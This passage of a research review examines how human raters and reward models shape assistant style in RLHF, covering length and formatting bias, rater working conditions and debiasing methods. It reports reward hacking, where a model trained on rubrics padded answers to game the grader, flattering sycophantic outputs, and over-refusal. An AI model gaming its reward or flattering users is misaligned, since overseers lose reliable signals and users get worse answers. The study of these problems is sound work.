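Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias, links it to established findings in cognitive psychology, and argues that it is partly why assistants' writing is so similar. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tended to favour answers to which base models gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct.

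The formula for ideal training shows why this could matter. Suppose that raters' liking for familiar text adds a × ln(starting probability) to an answer's score, where a measures how strong the liking is. For answers of equal quality, the formula becomes

new probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + a × strength)

If the starting model uses a stock phrase 60% of the time and an equally good alternative 40% of the time, and a is 0.5, training at strength 4 raises the stock phrase's share to 77%. As with random inattention, collecting more comparisons would not help.

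However, raters can have good reason to dislike unfamiliar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text is often defective when a model produces it by sampling unlikely words. Earlier research found that adding randomness to a model's word choices made its writing only slightly more novel but clearly less coherent. Matching answers for correctness rules out factual errors as the reason for raters' dislike, but not clumsy prose.

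Typicality bias explains stock phrasing better than it explains padding. Each added word makes an exact text less probable, so a preference for probable text would not by itself favour long answers.

### Whether a chosen trait is a flaw

If raters like longer and more structured answers, an assistant that writes them may be giving people what they want. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites work that splits the preference for length into how desirable an answer is and how much information it carries. It also cites evidence that attempts to remove the preference often overcorrect and make models worse. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone is not enough to fully identify which surface features are irrelevant to quality.

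Annotators' formatting preferences also seem too consistent to come from careless clicking. The Community Alignment dataset records who made each choice, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. No other feature divided the annotators as much. Learning an annotator's formatting preference from at most 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of their later choices.

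The contrary evidence comes from cases where raters' choices conflict with something they presumably care about. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares people's preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate safety scores. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the measures most critical to safety. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In both studies, raters may have relied on length instead of checking the content. If so, hidden errors and visible padding are related problems, because raters who cannot easily judge the substance reward a feature they can see.

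Some votes reflect things nobody could want in an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that, in one type of comparison, voters favoured whichever model appeared on the left. The *compar:IA* paper (2026), which covers the French government's equivalent of LMArena, suggests that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting. It also says that style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything.

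Tests from survey research could in principle separate them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow such tests in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A person with a genuine preference should give much the same answer weeks later, when the question is worded differently or the options appear in a different order. In the two datasets they studied, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. None of the length audits described here repeated the same pairs to see whether raters would make the same choices.

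There are few clear cases of people complaining about a style they had voted for, though such complaints would be useful evidence. When GPT-4o-mini reached the top few places on LMArena in 2024, observers doubted that such a small model belonged there. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too often.

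A sharper dispute followed in April 2025, over a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for the public to inspect. The model later fell in the rankings when LMArena controlled for style, tone and emoji.

Neither episode shows that the people who complained about the style had also voted for it. In the best-documented reversal, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up clicks and then withdrew the resulting version, which flattered users.

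Voters could also choose sincerely every time and still dislike the assistant trained on their choices. Someone who prefers a list for a packing question has not asked for lists in nearly every answer, and the 18% who prefer paragraphs would get lists too.

A general preference for longer answers is weak evidence of a flaw. Padding is a flaw, but these audits only count words, which doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If raters wanted a trait, its persistence after training is not a counterexample to the verification claim, because training produced what they preferred. Evasion on harmful prompts is a better counterexample, since raters could see the fault and still rewarded it.

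### From the choice to the trained model

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs of answers. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those absent from the pair. That supports the method, but the features only correlate with the choices, and the explanations may not give the real reasons because people often describe their own reasoning badly.

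An audit also cannot detect a preference about something that never varies among the answers being compared. The raters for Community Alignment and for PRISM, another dataset, had the same instructions but saw answers from different sources. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in style and in whether the model refused. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was prompted for four answers expressing different values, and they differed more in topic.

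Developers can check the data for some of these preferences and correct it before training. Lambert writes that developers often don't think to give raters criteria for length, formatting or sycophancy, but that length and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%. Guessing would score 25%.

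Removing a preference from the data does not always remove it from the model. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whatever the difference in length. With the Stack data, answers averaged 203 tokens before reinforcement learning, 257 after training on the original data, and 148 after training on the balanced data. With the RLCD data, reinforcement learning still lengthened answers from 59 tokens to 82, compared with 94 on the original data, even though the balanced data showed no preference for length.

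## How raters work in practice

By definition, a rater who looks for an easily detected flaw will recognise it. Whether hired raters look depends on the job, and preference data contains little information about that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public datasets usually leave out raters' workload, breaks and time on task. The evidence comes instead from journalists, academic studies of crowdworkers, and the few developers who have described their rating projects.

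### Minutes, wages and instructions

OSNews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report that Google's contract raters sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. The average task in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset collected at the chipmaker Nvidia, has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. That is roughly 1,000 words, which an ordinary reader needs about four minutes to read before checking anything, so a rater with a three-minute limit would have to skim.

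Raters in academic projects can work just as quickly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) selected 15 pairs of answers for each person and paid $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes, which allows at most two minutes a pair.

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) is the fullest recent account of a commercial workforce. GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's AI products. Generalists started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that the early full-time super raters earned $28–32 an hour, while those GlobalLogic later hired through other firms earned $18–22.

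Some of the rules discourage careful work, though low pay doesn't prove that raters are careless. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. If the company measures accuracy against a reference answer, a worker who flags a fault the reference missed will lose marks. Unpaid time also gives workers a reason to hurry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week, with about a third of those hours unpaid.

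Reporting on contractors for OpenAI and Meta has focused on people who label violent or abusive material. Fraizer recalls a 2023 Time investigation, which found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour for such work. The investigation shows how harsh the industry can be, but not how people compare two chatbot answers.

Part of Google's instructions to raters became public in December 2024, when TechCrunch reported a rule change. Raters for Google's Gemini assistant had been told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. The new rule told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", according to Android Authority, which quotes both versions. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question. A rater with no medical training can still judge the answer's tone and layout, so the new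 rule probably gives those features more influence. However, Google said these ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

Instructions can also lead raters to reward a fault they have noticed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers to train InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what it really cared about. A rater who followed the training instructions could see that an answer was harmful and still rank it above a refusal.

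There is little evidence on rater fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches with the most long runs. The trend was clear for only two of the three people, and none of them was comparing chatbot answers.

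Some crowdworkers use an AI model to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of them used one to produce text. According to research cited in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), nearly half carried on covertly after researchers asked them not to. These studies did not measure use by raters, who may be less tempted because picking one of two answers is less work than writing a paragraph. Raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better will pass its bias toward long answers into data that the developer believes is human.

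### What agreement measures

Developers usually check raters by having several people judge the same pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human raters approached 80% on 300 samples.

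Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 72.6% is equally consistent with a q of about 84% or about 16%, because raters who are usually wrong in the same way agree as often as raters who are usually right. Agreement therefore measures how consistent a group is, and checking whether the group is correct requires an outside standard.

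Researchers' own judgments are one such standard. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the same one of four answers 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of two-way comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

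By that measure, the raters of 2020 could hardly have done better. Yet the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some may have deferred to a colleague, but the higher agreement still suggests that a good part of ordinary disagreement comes from things one person overlooked, since a firm difference in taste would remain after a conversation.

People also disagree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. The participants had previously asked ChatGPT these questions themselves, so they should have been unusually well placed to judge the answers.

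Ghafouri and colleagues found a clearer case in the PRISM dataset. An assistant only repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored that answer 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. Recognizing this flaw takes no expertise, and the rater was evidently able to see it. The most likely explanation for the 47 is that they didn't read the answer carefully that time.

Raters who are individually inconsistent can still produce very consistent results in aggregate. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the results. Reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This means the combined results contain little random noise, but they could still be wrong, because a mistake that most raters make is as reproducible as a sound judgment.

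Filtering may also raise published agreement rates a lot. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers dropped untrusted raters and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 from differences in overall scores, and 0.268 for MultiPref. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.89, again after its developers kept the three ratings that agreed most.

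Keeping only the ratings that agree most closely can make raters seem more consistent than they are. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them must match, so a developer who keeps the three closest ratings will always record perfect agreement. The effect is milder for Nvidia, whose raters used a six-point scale and sometimes numbered only three. But if only two of five raters notice a visible flaw, the filter may still discard their ratings.

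### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the way an answer is written affects the errors people find in it. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, and another marked specific errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate which errors were really there.

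Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Difficult vocabulary had no such effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in complex answers.

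Most of this fits the verification claim, since factual errors take effort to check. The finding on repetition does not fit, because anyone who reads an answer can see that it repeats itself, yet crowdworkers also wrongly perceived assertive answers, and complex ones, as less repetitive than they were. In the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt as an attention check. The workers rated these below the genuine answer over 97% of the time, which shows that they usually read enough to recognise the topic.

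On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, crowdworkers scored 0.94 for whether an answer refused a reasonable request, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Refusing also lowered the overall quality score more than any other fault. The tasks were harmless ones, such as summarizing news and describing products, so these raters noticed needless refusals and marked them down. Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for over-refusal, at least on prompts that look innocent, but a more plausible one for padding and repetition.

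### Errors that raters share

Pooling several raters' votes removes some mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling helps when raters err independently, but not when they tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when everyone on a project is tired, hurried or working from the same poor instructions.

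Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias* framework expresses this in one line:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is how often raters would choose an answer under normal conditions, f is the share of judgments made under strain, and δ is how far strain moves those judgments. If a fifth of judgments are made under strain, and strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose some kind of answer, the overall rate rises by three points. An even split becomes 53%, which ideal training at strength 5 raises to 65%. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions does not reduce the three-point shift.

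Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For equal groups of n raters whose judgments have a correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is the headcount divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The paper proposes an audit and contains no data from raters, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers. The paper suggests that distress may make raters prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Only developers hold the records needed to test whether that preference grows with exposure to distressing material. The planned pilot would check whether the proposed measures work on public models, but it could not show that strained raters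 caused anything it found.

Some evidence suggests that raters' errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Vendors may also affect ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training caused this difference, though Translated's raters also had different prompts.

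The same equation applies when raters sometimes overlook a flaw. Suppose they notice it in 30% of pairs and always reject the flawed answer when they do. In the other 70%, they pick the flawed answer 80% of the time because it looks better, perhaps more thorough. The flawed answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons, so training rewards the flaw.

If the raters who miss a flaw chose at random, they would only weaken the penalty for it. Here their choices are not random, and the penalty becomes a reward. The outcome depends heavily on how many raters notice the flaw. The last column assumes ideal training at strength 5, starting from a model that shows the flaw in half of its answers.

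| Raters who notice the flaw | Flawed answer wins | Flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 56% | 77% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% |

Majority voting makes matters worse when each rater's chance of noticing the flaw is below the break-even point of 37.5%. If each rater independently notices it 30% of the time, the flawed answer wins 59% of majority votes with three raters and 89% with 101. A developer who saw the 89% figure would reasonably take it for a firm human preference.

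The percentages in the example are invented but not extreme, and every rater can see the flaw. If real flaws survive this way, they are evidence against the strict reading of the verification claim, that one round of training removes any flaw raters can see. They are less of a problem for the reading that covers a series of releases, because a developer who learns of the flaw can change how raters work.

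### Paying for better checking

A developer can hire experts, give raters more time or AI assistance, or write better rules. These remedies have different effects, and most of the evidence for them concerns errors that are hard to find.

Rater expertise matters least for flaws that anyone can spot. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science tasks and software experience for programming tasks. After filtering, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for programming, against 0.896 for general tasks, which had no such requirement. Since the specialist tasks were probably harder, the specialists may well have been worth their cost. Reward models trained on the full dataset also beat the best earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two tests. But that gain reflects the combined effect of new prompts, careful recruitment and filtering, and neither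 test was designed to measure whether raters had overlooked padding.

Giving raters more time should help more directly, but none of these projects varied only the time limit. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's summarization work. OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, and they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

AI assistance helps raters if it leaves some of the judgment to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made these raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to better-judged trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that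 a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it, which defeats the purpose of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues also found that using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones worked better than relying on either alone.

The cheaper option is to replace hurried raters with AI models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a 2026 comparison across 14 papers, found that AI models agreed with human coders more closely than crowdworkers did in 11 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI models averaged only 0.33 and the crowdworkers 0.20. AI graders in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but that may partly reflect shared biases. An AI grader that also favors thorough-looking answers, as the crowd does, would not fix the problem in the example above.

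Written rules look the most promising for visible flaws, because raters then know where to look. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a proposal to state several rules in plain language and collect a separate preference for each. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who judged whether an answer broke one specific rule agreed 88.9% of the time. Agreement on open-ended preferences is usually lower, although the tasks differ too much for a controlled comparison. General guidance is harder to assess. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters told to focus on substance mentioned style in only 5.9% of their written reasons, but style can sway people who never mention it.

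A rule helps only with the flaw it describes, and vague rules about when a model should refuse may only replace one problem with another. But a small change can be enough to correct a known flaw. In the example, the flaw is penalized instead of rewarded once the share of raters who notice it rises from 30% to 40%, and adding a yes-or-no question to the rating form might achieve that. OpenAI's raters answered eleven such questions when they evaluated InstructGPT, including ones about invented facts, harmful advice and sexual content, but none about padding.

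## How reward models respond to length and formatting

Raters do not directly correct the assistant when they mark down a flaw, because the assistant is trained on the reward model's scores. If those scores misrepresent the raters' choices, the assistant can learn a flaw that every rater disliked.

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may be responding to their length or to the extra information in them. Researchers separate the two with matched pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. If one answer is longer but otherwise the same, any gap between the two scores must come mostly from length.

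### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built matched pairs of answers for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. The test compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because any rewrite can make unrelated changes, such as smoothing the wording, that would be confused with the feature.

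The matching is still imperfect. In one published example, the short answer names three benefits of exercise, while the long one also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so the pair tests added detail as well as padding. The published instruction for removing structure also repeats the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs are unreliable.

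For every feature except vagueness, three crowdworkers judged each pair. They had about three or four minutes per pair and had to explain their choice in writing, so they are close to ordinary raters looking for a flaw. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about language processing research.

Four public reward models then scored the same pairs. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On average, the reward models tended to favor answers with more of a feature (correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favored answers with less (−0.12).

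The gap varies greatly between features. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

On structure, by contrast, the reward models and people mostly agreed. The reward models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two conflicted in only about 13% of cases. If assistants overuse lists, this test gives little reason to think the reward model is the cause, because people who see one pair at a time also seem to prefer lists.

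Sycophancy fell in between. The reward models favoured the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. The AI graders Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

People often disagreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report average agreement of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. That implies that all three people made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority, compared with 42% for structure. Weak or varied human preferences therefore account for some of the conflict over length, but they do not explain why people chose the longer answer so much less often than the reward models did. The human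 rate was 34%, and random voting would have moved it towards 50%.

### A fault added after the rating

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

The jargon figure helps to explain the gap. In ordinary data, experts often use technical terms, so people may choose an answer full of them because it is better. A reward model fitted to those choices can learn to reward the terms themselves. When a rewrite adds jargon without adding expertise, people's approval falls to 20.9%, while the reward models still favour the jargon in nearly half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs. The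 collection combines several datasets, so the people in the experiment were not the ones who made the original choices. For these reasons, it is unclear exactly how much of the gap arose during reward model training.

Length is the most telling case for the verification claim. Anyone can see that an answer is long, and the people who compared the pairs usually preferred the shorter one, yet the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. The flaw came from the models used in place of the raters, not from any inability to check the assistant's output. This counts against the strict reading of the claim, on which one run of training is enough.

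No person reviews the millions of scores that a training run uses, so a defender of the claim could reply that the scores are unchecked too. But the original claim is about answers that evaluators *cannot* check, and a developer can check a reward model for length bias with a few hundred matched pairs. The reply works better for the reading that covers a series of releases, because a developer who runs the test can repair the reward model before training the next assistant.

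In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues treat style biases as a litmus test for alignment. They argue that if developers can't control such trivial behaviour, they have little reason to expect to control anything consequential. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that developers have tried to control these biases and failed. In recent reward models, some developers appear to have overcorrected for length.

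### Newer reward models can penalise length

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question came with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the concise and wordy correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the concise answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones, by contrast, were less likely to pick a correct answer when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it.

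Their developers had selected the training data to remove the old preference for length. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of one of these families chose 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. It is reasonable to score the wordy answers somewhat lower, since nearly tripling the length of a school mathematics solution adds little, but it is a mistake to penalize padding more than a wrong answer.

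One of the newer models that penalised wordiness in mathematics still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on a broader test set (a correlation of 0.27). That correlation alone would have hidden the penalty. The matched comparison is more informative because the longer answers in the broader set may have been better.

### How much of the gain was length

A reward model's bias matters only if it changes what the trained model writes. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning on three datasets. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see what had raised the scores, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain occurred within bands, and the rest came from answers moving into longer, higher-scoring bands. The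 share within bands was 27% for RLCD and 53% for the technical questions in Stack.

They then removed the reward model altogether and used a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer exactly matches a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

| Dataset | Trained with the reward model | Trained on length alone |
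|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length reproduced almost all of the improvement. However, the judges were OpenAI models, which may also favour long answers. Length alone also can't explain every result. On WebGPT, the longest of every eight answers sampled from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens.

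Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. It discourages endless repetition, so the model may have had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

The reward models exaggerated raters' mild preference for longer answers. WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted raters' choices correctly only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little else of use. Because these were small models and early public datasets, the exact figures probably don't apply to current assistants.

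### Longer answers under rubrics

The problem persists when an AI grader with a rubric replaces the reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on medical and scientific questions. An AI grader decided which items in each question's own rubric an answer satisfied. In the medical run with the more accurate of two graders, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

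Three leading models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80.

The judges without rubrics still had instructions that listed five qualities to score, including conciseness, and described padding as a fault. These judges were also models, not people. Even so, the result suggests that the padding was easy to detect once a judge had been told to look for it.

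The design of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Of their total weight, 90.2% rewarded an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. An extra paragraph could therefore earn points with little chance of losing any. During training, the share of "include this" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers to a given question also tended to satisfy more of the "include this" items, but there was no such pattern for the "avoid this" items.

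Mahmoud and colleagues say that these are correlations and do not establish the cause. They did not run the obvious test, which would be to train a second model on rubrics with more "avoid this" items, and they ran each configuration only once. The AI grader also mattered. With the same medical questions and rubrics, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under a less accurate grader and 2.8 times under a more accurate one.

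### Repairs

Balancing the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, can make a reward model less accurate. With WebGPT, the model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Another experiment subtracted a penalty for length from the reward during training. With WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward. With RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

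Later repairs work better but have a similar trade-off. Several studies measure it with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model that judges only content should be equally accurate whichever answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the right answer scored higher, so guessing would give 50%.

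| Reward model and repair | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, no repair | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| FsfairX, penalty for each character | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| FsfairX, fitted length correction | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| FsfairX, edited neurons | 89% | 76% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no repair | 88% | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 74% | 69% | 57% |

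*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the results for FsfairX, a public reward model. The fitted correction estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. It overcorrected badly, leaving FsfairX much more accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the right answer was. The paper's own method finds the internal units whose activity tracks features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixes each at a typical value. It changed FsfairX very little on this benchmark.

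Wang and colleagues produced the Gemma results by estimating how giving more weight to each training comparison would affect errors on each part of RM-Bench, then retraining with weights chosen to improve the hardest part while worsening the easiest. The hardest part gained 14 points and the easiest lost almost exactly as many. They also chose the weights using the same benchmark they then used to measure success. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

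Matched pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given flaw, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these comparisons per feature. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from two features, with conflict falling by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. Conflict fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, also within the margin of error. A rise for structure would make sense, because the new comparisons taught the reward models to mark down a feature people liked.

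Other methods act on the reward model's internal workings. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second network to infer a feature, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal state. The method then trains the reward model to predict raters' choices while making that feature harder for the second network to infer. Unlike a simple penalty, this can also reduce a bias that is not proportional to length.

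*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) adjusts only the last step of a reward model's calculation, which turns the model's internal state into a score. On Arena pairs where style favored the response the voter rejected, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 33% to 51%, which is still only about as good as guessing.

The results are more encouraging for the assistant, which is what matters in the end. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with an unrepaired reward model, its answers grew from 274 words to 331. With the repaired version, they grew only to 285, and an AI judge rated their quality slightly higher. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose training examples for a Llama model. Its answers grew from 1,968 characters to 2,368 without a repair and shrank to 1,881 with a penalty for each character. The penalty lowered the model's win rate from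 49.7% to 46.9% on an ordinary benchmark score, but raised it from 37.8% to 44.0% on a version that corrects for length. Whether this repair improved the assistant therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for long answers was justified.

### When a repair creates another fault

Suppressing one bias in a reward model can lead training to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A reward model usually has several related weaknesses, so if a penalty removes the gain from longer responses, training can still raise the score by exploiting the others.

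In the experiment mentioned earlier, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers but made it more confident and less accurate on trivia. The experiment included four training runs at each of three penalty settings. With the penalty at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning itself. The model's confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

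Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to hedging. Expressions of doubt make a response longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores. *One Bias After Another* measured that tendency by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, and found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%.

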